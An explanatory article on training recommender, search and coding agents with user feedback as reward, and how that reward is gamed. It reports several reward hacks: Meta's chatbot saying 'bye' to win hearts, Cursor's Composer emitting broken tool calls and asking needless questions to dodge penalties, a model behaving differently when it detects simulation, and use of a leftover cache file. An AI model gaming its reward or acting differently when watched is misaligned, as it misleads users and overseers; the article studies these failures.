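# User feedback as a reward for recommender and search agents: what it improves and how it is gamed

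## How a click or a rating becomes a reward

A recommender system suggests items a user may want, such as films, products or news, without waiting for a query, while a search engine returns items in response to one. Both select a few items from a very large stock, usually in stages. A fast, crude filter cuts millions of candidates to a few hundred, a slower model ranks those, and a last step reorders the top of the list for variety, freshness or business reasons. Operators can't specify by hand what each user will find useful, so they let the systems learn from user feedback, which is anything users do or say that the system records as a sign of how well it served them. Ratings and survey answers are explicit feedback, while clicks, viewing time and rephrased queries are implicit, because the operator has to infer the user's opinion from behaviour.

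Over the past few years researchers and companies have built large language models into recommender and search systems. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts this work by the job the model does. In recommendation, the model may talk with the user, write and revise descriptions of users and items, or run the whole system. In search, it may split a task into parts, rewrite the query, operate tools or summarise the results. In both, it may also simulate the user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30 papers on recommenders that use these models in 2024 and about 90 in 2025.

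Here, an agent is a language-model system that chooses actions (searching, calling tools, recommending, replying) over one or more steps. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) is stricter, counting a system as fully autonomous only if it decides at run time whether to search again, ask a question or stop, which rules out a fixed chain of prompts. For learning from feedback, the range of actions matters more than this distinction. A conventional ranker can get more clicks only by reordering a list, but an agent also chooses what to ask, how to describe an item and when to propose a purchase. It therefore has many more ways to improve the feedback it gets, some of them useful to the user and some not.

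### One request for a hotel

Suppose a user asks a hotel-search agent for somewhere "quiet, near the station, under 120 euros". The agent turns the price into a filter and the station into a distance limit. Few hotel databases have a field for quiet, so the agent searches guest reviews for remarks about noise. It finds forty candidates, picks five and writes a sentence on each. The user opens the second hotel, spends four minutes on its page, books it and gives the agent a thumbs-up. A month later, the user returns to plan another trip. The click, the time on the page, the booking, the thumbs-up and the return visit are all logged as feedback, but none of them records whether the room was quiet.

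The click is evidence that something about the entry deserved a closer look. That could have been the photograph, the price, the agent's sentence or the entry's place near the top of the list, since people are more likely to click higher entries regardless of quality. More clicks also don't always mean better results. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) describes a change that removed inferior choices from the rental platform's search map. People who booked clicked 6.8% fewer results before they reached the listing they wanted, which would have looked like a failure if Airbnb had scored the change by clicks, but uncancelled bookings rose by 1.9%.

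A long visit after a click (a "long click") rules out an accidental click or instant disappointment, but it doesn't always mean interest. A user might spend four minutes on a page looking for the parking rules. Tan, Tang and colleagues (2023) report in *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* that an earlier Airbnb model trained on both bookings and long clicks increased long clicks but not bookings.

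A booking is the strongest evidence so far because it costs the user money. But it reflects what the user expected of the hotel before staying there, and the user chose from only the five hotels on offer, which may all have been poor. A missing booking is harder to interpret, because a user who gets the hotel's name from the agent and then books by phone has found what they wanted, but no booking is recorded. Airbnb's main measure is bookings that nobody cancels. The map experiment also tracked trips that ended in a five-star rating, which comes from a guest who has seen the room, and these trips rose by 2%.

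The thumbs-up is the only one of the five signals that the user meant as an opinion. But the user is judging the reply before taking the trip, and may give a thumbs-up for a friendly tone as easily as for a good hotel. Such feedback is also rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and users often gave them to end a chat warmly.

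A user's return the next month seems closest to what an operator cares about, but people also come back out of habit or for loyalty points, and a delighted guest who does not travel again for a year looks the same in the log as a lost customer. It is also hard to tell which of the agent's replies brought a person back. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher (5% for thumbs-up). This correlation between quick and slow signals is modest, and it may arise because people who already liked the chatbot give more hearts.

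### Two objectives

A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose its next action. The hotel agent's policy takes in the request, the conversation so far, anything the agent has stored about the user and the latest search results, and outputs the next search, question or recommendation. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what users value. Any reward made from user feedback is a proxy metric, but an operator may also watch a proxy metric on a dashboard without using it as a reward.

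Call the policy π. Let fₜ be the feedback that the system records after step t, turned into a number, and let vₜ be what that step was really worth to the user. Over n steps there are then two objectives:

F(π) = E[ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ | π ]

V(π) = E[ v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ | π ]

E is the average over users, requests and chance when the agent follows π. The first line, F, is the expected sum of recorded feedback, and the second, V, is the expected sum of value to the user. An operator who wants to serve people wants to raise V, but training optimizes F because the log contains fₜ and not vₜ. The value of the hotel recommendation depends on how the user slept, whether the agent left a better hotel off the list, and perhaps whether the user would still endorse the choice a year later. If one policy finds quiet rooms and another finds rooms with good photographs above a nightclub, but both earn the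 same feedback, training does not favor the first. Training will also make a change that raises F even if it lowers V.

Somebody also has to decide how an event becomes a number, and a good deal depends on that. *MERIT* (2025), a model for ranking hotels on a travel platform, uses three labels: no click, a click without an order, and a click with an order. Airbnb's ranker has a longer ladder. Tan and colleagues split the chance that a search result ends in an uncancelled booking into six steps and multiply them:

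P(uncancelled booking) = P(click) × P(long click | click) × P(payment page | long click) × P(request | payment page) × P(host accepts | request) × P(nobody cancels | host accepts)

The bar means "given". Training weights each step in proportion to how often it has led to an uncancelled booking in past data. If, say, two long clicks in a hundred did so, a long click gets a weight of 0.02. Separate parts of the model predict rejections by the host and cancellations by either side, so that the ranking can avoid them. The ladder is needed because clicks and similar actions outnumber bookings by about a hundred to one. A model that learns from bookings alone ignores most of its evidence, and in one that learns from unweighted clicks, the clicks swamp the bookings. The weights are sensible while long clicks keep leading to bookings at the old rate. If a policy learned to produce long clicks whether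 or not they led to bookings, that rate would change, and the weights would be wrong until someone recalculated them.

Some search agents avoid this difficulty because they don't learn from users. According to *SE-Search* (2026), Search-R1 learns to use a search tool from rule-based rewards on its final answer. That works for questions with an answer key, but a request like "quiet, near the station, under 120 euros" has none.

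### Five routes from feedback to behaviour

One way to use feedback is to train a reward model, which predicts the feedback a response would get. At Meta, Han and colleagues collected a million examples of chatbot conversations, each labelled "heart" or "no heart", and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. The model estimates the probability that a reply would earn a heart, even if no user has seen that reply. The researchers then trained the chatbot to raise that probability together with scores for helpfulness and safety. A reward model for the hotel agent could score thousands of draft answers overnight without showing them to travellers. However, it would add a source of error, because the policy would be trained on predicted reactions instead of real ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a practical stand-in for satisfaction,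 and they ran into reward hacking, in which a policy raises the reward without delivering what its designers meant the reward to measure.

An operator can also update the policy directly on user interactions, so that this week's bookings change next week's agent. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) came close to this with a system from the Chinese retailer JD.com, described in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*. They trained a language model in two rounds on logs from a deployed shopping agent. For the first round they kept about 7,000 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model wrote several answers to each request, each with a ranked list of products. The reward depended on the purchased product's rank, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for third, and 0 if it was missing from the top ten. An answer that broke the required format received −1. Training then made the higher-scoring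 answers more likely.

The second round used shoppers' follow-up messages. Another language model classified each message, for instance as open criticism, a bare rejection, or a requirement the agent could have worked out for itself. A copy of the shopping model was then given the follow-up message and acted as a teacher. The ordinary model, which was not given the message, learned to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

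After both rounds, the purchased product came first in 42% of test cases, up from 27%. An LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs in place of a person) found that the share of replies that dealt with the shopper's complaint rose from about 55% to 60%. These results are offline, meaning the researchers replayed old logs and did not test the retrained agent with shoppers. The ranking test also counts every product except the purchased one as a miss, even if the buyer would have liked another better. Much also depends on how the classifier interprets shoppers' behaviour. Open criticism made up only 8% of the follow-up examples, while about two thirds were requirements that the agent supposedly should have inferred. In one case the shopper neither replied nor bought anything, and the researchers counted the silence as a complete rejection, which it may have been. Zhang and colleagues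 suggest repeating the training as new logs come in, which would create a feedback loop, where the agent's output shapes the behaviour it later learns from.

Feedback can change an agent without any training if the agent writes it into its memory or its prompt. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo describe an update rule in which the agent condenses what has just happened into a short note and merges it with what it already holds. After the hotel booking, the notes might read "wants quiet rooms, limit 120 euros, turned down the Hotel Central". The change takes effect immediately and affects only that user, as do any mistakes. The agent may lose an important requirement if it condenses too much, and it keeps outdated facts if it condenses too little. If an employer set the 120-euro limit, for example, the agent may still be hiding better hotels when the user plans a honeymoon. Some systems compare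 the notes with the user's behaviour. In RAH, a framework covered in a survey by Zhang and colleagues, one agent drafts a description of the user's personality, another uses it to predict what the user will do, and a critic sends it back for revision until the predictions match the behaviour. The notes then fit what the user does, which may not be what the user would want.

User feedback can also act as a reward, less obviously, through release decisions. Before an operator gives everyone a new version of an agent, it usually runs an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to different versions, and keeps the version with the better metrics. Fifty such choices in a row push the product a long way towards whatever raises those metrics, even if no version was ever trained on feedback. A reward model can do some of this selection before the live test. Han and colleagues scored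 ten versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the change in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, and they recommend using the score to screen releases, alongside separate checks on safety, factual accuracy and helpfulness. Those checks are needed because, when the same reward model both trains the policy and approves the release, its flaws will affect both steps. Zhang and colleagues point out in the survey that live tests also have limits, since click rates and time on site do not directly reflect satisfaction and a bad test version annoys real people. This is one reason for the interest in simulated users, which are models that produce replies, clicks or ratings in place of real users.

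Lastly, feedback can guide other agents that redesign the system. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes industrial systems in which language-model agents work as machine-learning engineers, revising model designs, learning algorithms and reward functions in response to offline and live results. Its own agent can change only a bounded set of strategy settings, which makes it less powerful but lets people audit its changes. *CORAL* (2026) notes that most such agents still work on the model or the offline pipeline, and that few continually intervene in a live system and adapt to the measured effects. Unlike the other routes, this one can change the reward itself. An engineering agent at the hotel site might find in a two-week test that counting long visits double increases bookings, and rewrite the reward to count them that way. Every later version of the search agent would then learn from a reward that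 no person chose.

### Where the objectives part, and what to do about it

However feedback is turned into a reward, the feedback (F) can differ from the value to the user (V) in four ways. The measurement can be biased, as when a hotel gets clicks because of its place on the page. Users can approve of things that do not serve them, such as a charming description of a noisy hotel. The agent can change users' tastes, beliefs or ratings so that feedback rises while the service stays the same. The data can also be contaminated by the system's own earlier choices or by outsiders, such as a hotel owner who pays for clicks.

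Researchers and operators disagree about which of these matters most, and so about what to do. Some would train agents on what users do and fix faults as they appear, because in their view nothing else reflects real users at such scale. Others would correct the signal first, because they argue that a policy trained on a distorted log will learn the distortion. A third group sees the reward itself as the problem. They argue that an agent rewarded whenever users respond well has an incentive to change the users, even if their responses are recorded with perfect accuracy.

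## The case for training agents on what users do

Developers normally train a chatbot's reward model on the judgments of paid annotators, who compare replies by following guidelines that researchers wrote. Those who would rather train agents on user behaviour, and fix the faults as they appear, object to this method. Han and colleagues argue that annotators are not the users, so the chatbot ends up serving the researchers' idea of a good reply. An annotator can check that a hotel recommendation is polite, on topic and under 120 euros, but only the traveller can find out whether it was the right hotel.

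Simulated users are another substitute, but they introduce their own errors. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer, trains Composer mostly on simulated programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so an agent that practises on a simulated user learns partly from the simulator's mistakes. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model also sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently than it does in production.

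Real behaviour is also plentiful and current. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion tool at the Chinese company Tencent, which suggests code as a programmer types. It has over 10,000 daily users who make 273 requests each on average, or about 2.7 million requests a day. Much of that work depends on private code and in-house rules that never appear on the public internet. An annotated data set starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, while behaviour continues to reflect new hotels, prices and software.

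Behaviour is most convincing as evidence when the user has to use the result. A programmer who gets a bad suggestion has to fix it, because the code must run. Dong and colleagues built a system that waits until the programmer moves on, then trains the model to suggest the code that ended up where the suggestion was made. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The study compared earlier months with later ones rather than randomly assigned groups, so part of the rise may have other causes.

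Chatbot users make similar corrections in words. A reply such as "no, nearer the station" shows both that the answer was wrong and what was wrong with it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on such replies in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using the same teacher method as JD.com's second round of training. The trained models did better on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following, with no loss of other abilities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains, using people's long-term chat histories and their comments on replies. The paper predicts major further gains from a live loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations. Its experiments used a fixed set of data, though, so evidence from live products has to come from the companies that run them.

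### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues considered three signals from users of Meta's chatbot: hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They wanted one that was common enough to train on, easy to read as approval, and related to whether people came back. Hearts had the strongest link with later activity, even after the researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. The researchers admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes" and that they check its quality afterwards. Hearts are rare, but Meta has enough traffic to collect 100,000 of them.

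Those hearts were the positive examples for the reward model, a classifier called P[Love], which scores each reply using up to ten earlier turns of the conversation as context. Han and colleagues tested it on 5,000 later conversations and found that it scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one about 85% of the time. It showed only a slight bias towards longer replies, a common fault in reward models. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it gave justified refusals low scores because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data did little to remove the bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to address it.

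Annotators usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, whereas a user gives a heart to a single reply in a single conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much this difference matters, using a public set of annotator comparisons. They discarded one reply from each pair, labelled the remaining replies good or bad, and trained a reward model on them. Its accuracy at picking the better of two replies fell by only 3%. This experiment did not test another possible problem with hearts, which is that a user may be responding to something said earlier in the conversation.

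They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 model on three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. One reward was P[Love], and the other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from annotators' judgments. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, a reward model scored them, and training made the best one more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers produced three versions of the chatbot by changing the weight on P[Love] while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed.

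| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

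The correlation of 0.95 between P[Love] scores and live heart rates came from versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts, so it is weaker evidence for training on the scores than for using them to screen releases. A policy trained against a classifier will learn to produce replies that the classifier overrates, and a correlation among models that weren't trained this way can't show how many such replies there are. In the live test, the two trained versions ranked in the same order on both measures. Their average P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

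The drawbacks are harder to interpret. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but the score comes from a reward model run on a fixed set of prompts, and no user in the live test rated helpfulness. The percentages also mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Han and colleagues trained the helpfulness model so that a gap of d between two scores corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that annotators prefer the higher-scoring reply. If the published averages are on that scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 is a real loss but a smaller one than "16% less helpful" suggests, because annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

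Hearts often come at the end of a conversation, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one in the training data. The aggressive version of the chatbot started saying goodbye to people who had typed "ok" or gibberish, sometimes several times in a row. Per million messages, the baseline gets about 1,000 hearts and says "bye" in 7,200 messages, while the aggressive version gets about 1,280 hearts and says it in 28,000. That is about 74 extra "bye" messages for each extra heart. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the moderate version, but its ratio is worse. It gained 97 hearts and 12,800 "bye" messages, or about 132 messages for each heart.

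Some of those farewells were no doubt appropriate, and they can't account for much of the rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" still got hearts at twice the average rate, the 20,800 extra messages would have brought in about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A warmer manner may suit someone who came for company, but a traveller would rather be asked about the budget. Warmth can also go too far, as it did in the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

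Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, which reduces the risk that more cheerful users ended up with the more cheerful chatbot. But the significance test treats each of the million prompts per version as independent, even though one person sends many prompts and some people give hearts more readily than others. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the published figures. The 28% rise would remain significant at the usual 5% level unless the variance were about nine times what the test assumes. The 9.7% rise, which has a p-value of 0.034, would stop being significant with 17% more variance. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of 0.02 between the same user's reactions would increase the variance by that much.

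Han and colleagues limited the hacking by trying several weights and choosing the moderate one. They suggest that a better remedy would be to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that the chatbot can't increase its reward by getting hearts for unhelpful replies.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Meta trained a model once on a stored set of hearts and then tested it. In March 2026, Cursor described how it continuously trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer is neither a recommender nor a search engine, and Cursor is reporting on its own product, but its account describes live training in unusual detail.

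Each training cycle starts with people using the current version of Composer in their editors. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues want it to be fast so that the model learns from its own recent actions. They expect that a model trained on an older version's actions would be more likely to keep strengthening a habit after it stopped helping. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and progress shows only over large batches.

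In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Outsiders also can't tell how much these measures overlap with the reward. Part of the reward comes from the agent's edits, but Cassano describes the signals only as signs that a user was happy or sad with the model's output. If lasting edits are rewarded, a rise in them shows that training worked but is weaker evidence that users are better off.

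The cycle also produced two reward hacks. In one, Composer exploited how Cursor handled invalid tool calls. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, reasonably assuming it was junk. If a good result earns +1 and a bad one −1, an honest attempt at a task that Composer completes 30% of the time earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken tool call earns 0, because the example never reaches training. Since 0 is higher than −0.4, Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

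The other hack was harder to separate from good behaviour. Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Programmers want such questions when a request is ambiguous, so a flat penalty on them would have made the agent rush ahead when it should ask. But a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions the agent had already asked. Without intervention, the share of interactions in which Composer edited anything would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, though it has not published the new formula.

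Cursor plans to train on simulated tasks as well as user feedback. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and Cursor can see which attempts went better. A real user's request yields only one attempt, and a single failure doesn't show whether the agent did badly or the task was hard. Live failures also annoy customers, whereas simulated ones waste only computing time. The model must be good before live training can start, because people who stop using an agent stop giving feedback on it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that live training is "the cherry on top". Cassano hopes it will eventually make a large contribution.

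### Kuaishou's play time

The largest test comes from a recommender system, OneRec, at the Chinese company Kuaishou, whose short-video app and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, have 400 million daily users. OneRec generates recommendations directly, much as a language model generates words, instead of passing candidates through the usual series of filters. Its first version learned from a reward model. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test in which this version roughly matched the older system on its own. When the reward model also chose among its outputs, it raised the time people spent in the app by 0.54% (1.24% in Lite).

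For the second version, Kuaishou's engineers wanted to learn from users directly. They explain in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) that the reward model took so much computing that the first version could practise on only 1% of users, and that the policy might exploit the reward model's errors. They chose play time as the new signal because it exists for every video. Raw play time would favour long videos, however, so they compare each video with others of similar length in the same user's history:

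q = (past videos of similar length that the user played for no longer than this one) ÷ (all past videos of similar length)

If a user plays a one-minute clip for 50 seconds, and played 80 of their last 100 clips of similar length for 50 seconds or less, then q is 0.8. The quarter of videos with the highest q in each training batch count as +1. Any video the user pressed "dislike" on counts as −1, and the rest have no effect on training.

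This accounts for video length and keeps the tastes of users who watch in short bursts from being ignored. But because the comparison is with the user's own history, the videos that bore a user least count as positive examples, even if the app bores that user all day. If every recommendation became a little worse, the reward would hardly change once users' histories reflected the decline.

One of Kuaishou's experiments supports the claim that feedback should be current and should concern the system's own choices. The engineers trained one version of OneRec on reactions to videos that the older system had recommended. In the main app, time spent rose by 0.17%, but the number of videos watched fell by 0.9% and comments by 5%. They trained another version on about the same amount of data, but included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations. Time spent rose by 0.23%, videos watched by 0.7%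 and comments by 6.4%.

A further experiment compared user feedback with the reward model, using the new architecture for both. Relative to the first OneRec, play-time feedback raised time in the main app by 0.30% and the reward model raised it by 0.27%. The reward model did far better on comments (up 15.5%, against 0.9%) and likes (up 6.6%, against 2.4%). The engineers attribute this to the rewards, since the reward model combined several goals while the feedback reward was mostly play time. The comparison also gives an idea of the noise, because the version trained on user feedback had the same design as the better version in the previous experiment, where comments rose by 6.4% instead of 0.9%. The engineers publish no margins of error, so small differences between these results are weak evidence.

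One argument for rewards based on user feedback is that they can avoid reward hacking. This is true in a narrow sense, because a system can't exploit errors in a reward model if it doesn't have one. The system can still learn to pick videos that people keep watching but aren't glad they watched, and a measure based on play time would count this as success.

In the final test, which ran for a week on 5% of traffic, OneRec-V2 raised time in the app by 0.47% (0.74% in Lite) over the first version. For somebody who spends an hour a day in the main app, that is about 17 seconds. Seven-day retention rose by less than 0.1% in both apps. The second version also had a new architecture, so the change of reward explains only part of the gain. Time in the app is also close to what the system was trained on, since people who play videos for longer stay in the app for longer. *OneReason Technical Report*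 (2026) evaluates a later Kuaishou system by revenue and impressions in a ten-day live test, and these measures are even further from anything a user would recognise as a benefit.

OneRec-V2 had handled only some of the requests in that 5% group. In a separate group it handled every request, and likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 13% to 31%. Views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little history, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite. The engineers call this drop a critical challenge. Viewers have no reason to complain about videos they were never shown, but newcomers who post videos may find that almost nobody sees them.

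### When a hack becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training invites more reward hacking than simulation, because the policy can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data or computes the reward. But they argue that live hacks are also harder to get away with. An agent that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, with nothing outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and react badly when it fails. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a policy that earns more of it is better by definition, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve the training.

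The part of the argument that holds by definition assumes that recorded feedback (F) and value to the user (V) agree, so it doesn't cover reward hacks, where they disagree. The rest is an empirical claim about detection, which depends on someone noticing the hack. If users notice a problem and react in a way that the reward counts, training discourages the behaviour without anyone intervening. Someone at the company may also notice it. Otherwise the hack looks like an improvement, and the next training cycle strengthens it.

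In the published cases, it was mostly the company, not its users, that noticed the problem. Monitoring caught Composer asking needless questions. Each question looks sensible to the user who gets it, and the pattern was visible only in the falling rate of edits across many users. At Meta, researchers found the chatbot's farewells by reading transcripts and counting how often a word appeared, while users were giving that version more hearts than any other. At Kuaishou, engineers saw that new videos were losing views because they tracked those views separately from time in the app.

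Cursor's later release, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, reports new hacks in simulated tasks that asked the agent to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the agent found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted code was. Cursor detected these hacks with monitoring agents, with no user involved. Jackson and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about simulation, since someone outside the benchmark can look for hacks there too. This also weakens their claim for live training, because much of the protection comes from monitoring, which a company can use in either setting.

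Coding is also a favourable case for the argument, because bad code often crashes or fails a test within the hour and the programmer is competent to judge it. Dong and colleagues measure the share of suggestions accepted and the share of all code that the model wrote, and call these measures "un-gamifiable". But a model can raise its acceptance rate by staying silent whenever it is unsure, and they found that too many examples of silence in the training data made their model overly cautious. The second measure guards against this, but it rose by much less than the acceptance rate, from 35.2% to 38.3%. They also concede that the code a programmer keeps may be a quick hack or a dirty workaround. Such code can satisfy the programmer because it runs today and its faults are hidden, and the model then learns to write more of it.

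The hotel agent is in a worse position because its user can discover a noisy room only after the trip, and can't discover that the agent left a quieter hotel off the list. If the agent learns to describe rooms in a way that gets bookings and a thumbs-up, the user complains weeks later or not at all. A system that updates every five hours could go through more than 140 versions in a month, so by the time complaints came in, engineers would have many versions to search and the habit might be well established. An agent might also learn to mislead only the people who won't notice, as has happened in some experiments with simulated users.

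Advocates of live training can fairly reply that annotators miss things too, and that a company that never looks at real use will not learn about these faults. Cursor would not have found its problem with clarifying questions on a benchmark that rewarded finished tasks and had no user to answer them. This supports watching users closely, which an operator can do without putting every reaction into the reward. If the operator does train on reactions, the argument about bug reports holds only for faults its monitoring catches, and monitoring works best for faults that someone has already thought of. Counting "bye", for example, is easy once someone has read the transcripts and knows to look for it.

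## The case for correcting the signal first

Operators like to train on behaviour partly because there is so much of it. More data averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction. If people tend to click whatever is at the top of a page, a billion clicks will only add to the apparent evidence that the top result is the best. Some researchers therefore want to correct the signal before training a policy on it. They treat feedback as a biased measurement, and argue that an operator who knows the size of the bias can remove it.

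### Clicks as comparisons

The bias they have studied most is position bias, the tendency of items placed higher to get more clicks whatever their quality. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave an early example in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002). People judged three ranking methods used on a university search engine to be very different in quality, yet the average position of the results users clicked was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three. Users had picked the most promising of the results they saw, even when none was good.

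Joachims concluded that a click can show that one result looked better than another, but not that the result is relevant. Suppose a user clicks results 1, 3 and 7. If the user read from the top, they must have passed over result 2 to reach result 3, so 3 probably looked better than 2. By the same reasoning, 7 probably looked better than 2, 4, 5 and 6.

He trained a search engine on comparisons like these, taken from 260 queries by about 20 AI researchers and students. To test it against Google, he merged the two rankings into one list, so that however far down users read, they had seen about the same number of top results from each. The trained ranking got more clicks on 29 queries and Google on 13, while the other 46 were ties or got no clicks. Merging the lists is a clever way to keep position from favouring either ranking, but the trained ranking may not suit people outside that one university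 department.

The comparisons depend on users reading from the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues checked this with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). Students used Google to answer ten questions while the researchers recorded where they looked. In a second round, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the order of all the results on the page for others. This round produced usable recordings from only 16 students, five of whom saw reversed pages.

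The students did respond to quality. On reversed pages, the average click position moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But position also affected their choices. In the first round, students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more. In the second round, they still favored the top result even when independent judges thought the second was better. On unaltered pages of that kind, students clicked only the top result five times and only the second twice. On swapped pages, the counts were ten and seven. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because users seem to assume that the search engine ranks the best result first. They also found that people click worse results when the whole list is worse, so a click on a poor page is weaker evidence than a click on a good one.

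Comparisons were more reliable. In the first round, the rule that a clicked result is better than the skipped results above it agreed with human judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another about 90% of the time. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy. The rule's serious weakness is that it can favor a clicked result only over results above it, so every comparison contradicts the current order, and a click on the top result produces no comparison. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that algorithms trained this way tend to reverse the ranking unless engineers add something to prevent it.

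### Dividing by the chance that users look

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel propose giving each click a weight instead. In their simplest model, a user clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant. The chance of examination depends only on the result's position, so for any one result:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

Now count each click as 1 ÷ P(examined), and each showing without a click as 0. The average over many showings is:

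P(click) ÷ P(examined) = P(relevant)

Inverse-propensity weighting, a method from causal inference, divides each click by its propensity, which here is the chance that a user looks at the result. If only one user in three looks at a position, each click there counts as three, to estimate how many clicks the result would have received if everyone had looked. The operator doesn't need to know whether a user who didn't click saw the result, because a showing without a click counts as zero either way.

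Suppose a search engine shows items A and B 1,000 times each. A is near the top, where users examine it 90% of the time, and B is lower, where they examine it 30% of the time.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in 1,000 showings | 180 | 120 |
| Raw click rate | 18% | 12% |
| Chance of examination | 90% | 30% |
| Corrected relevance | 20% | 40% |
| Corrected relevance if the operator puts B's examination rate at 60% | 20% | 20% |

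The raw clicks put A ahead, but the correction makes B twice as relevant as A. If the operator wrongly believes that users examine B 60% of the time, the two items tie, which is a large error but still closer to the truth than the raw clicks. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous. If the operator puts it at 15%, B's relevance comes out at 80%, and a middling item looks excellent. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel found the same asymmetry in simulations, where overestimating small examination rates was tolerable but underestimating them could do harm.

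Large weights also magnify random error. With 1,000 showings, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for A and 3.4 for B, because each click on B counts three times as much. Engineers often cap the weights (called clipping), which makes the results steadier but leaves some of the bias.

The operator can find the examination rates by swapping results at random. If users click the same item on 18% of showings in A's place and 6% in B's place, they examine A's place three times as often. The operator needs only this ratio, since multiplying every rate by the same number does not change which item ranks highest. Some users see a worse list during the test, but the test needs only a small share of the traffic.

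The researchers simulated clicks from a large set of human relevance ratings, and about a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results. With enough clicks, the corrected ranker came close to one trained on all the human ratings. The uncorrected ranker hardly improved with more clicks, and in a related test five times as many had no effect on it. This is the strongest evidence against relying on volume alone. When there were few clicks, however, the uncorrected ranker did better, because the correction's weights added noise. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the correction assumes, which real users may not.

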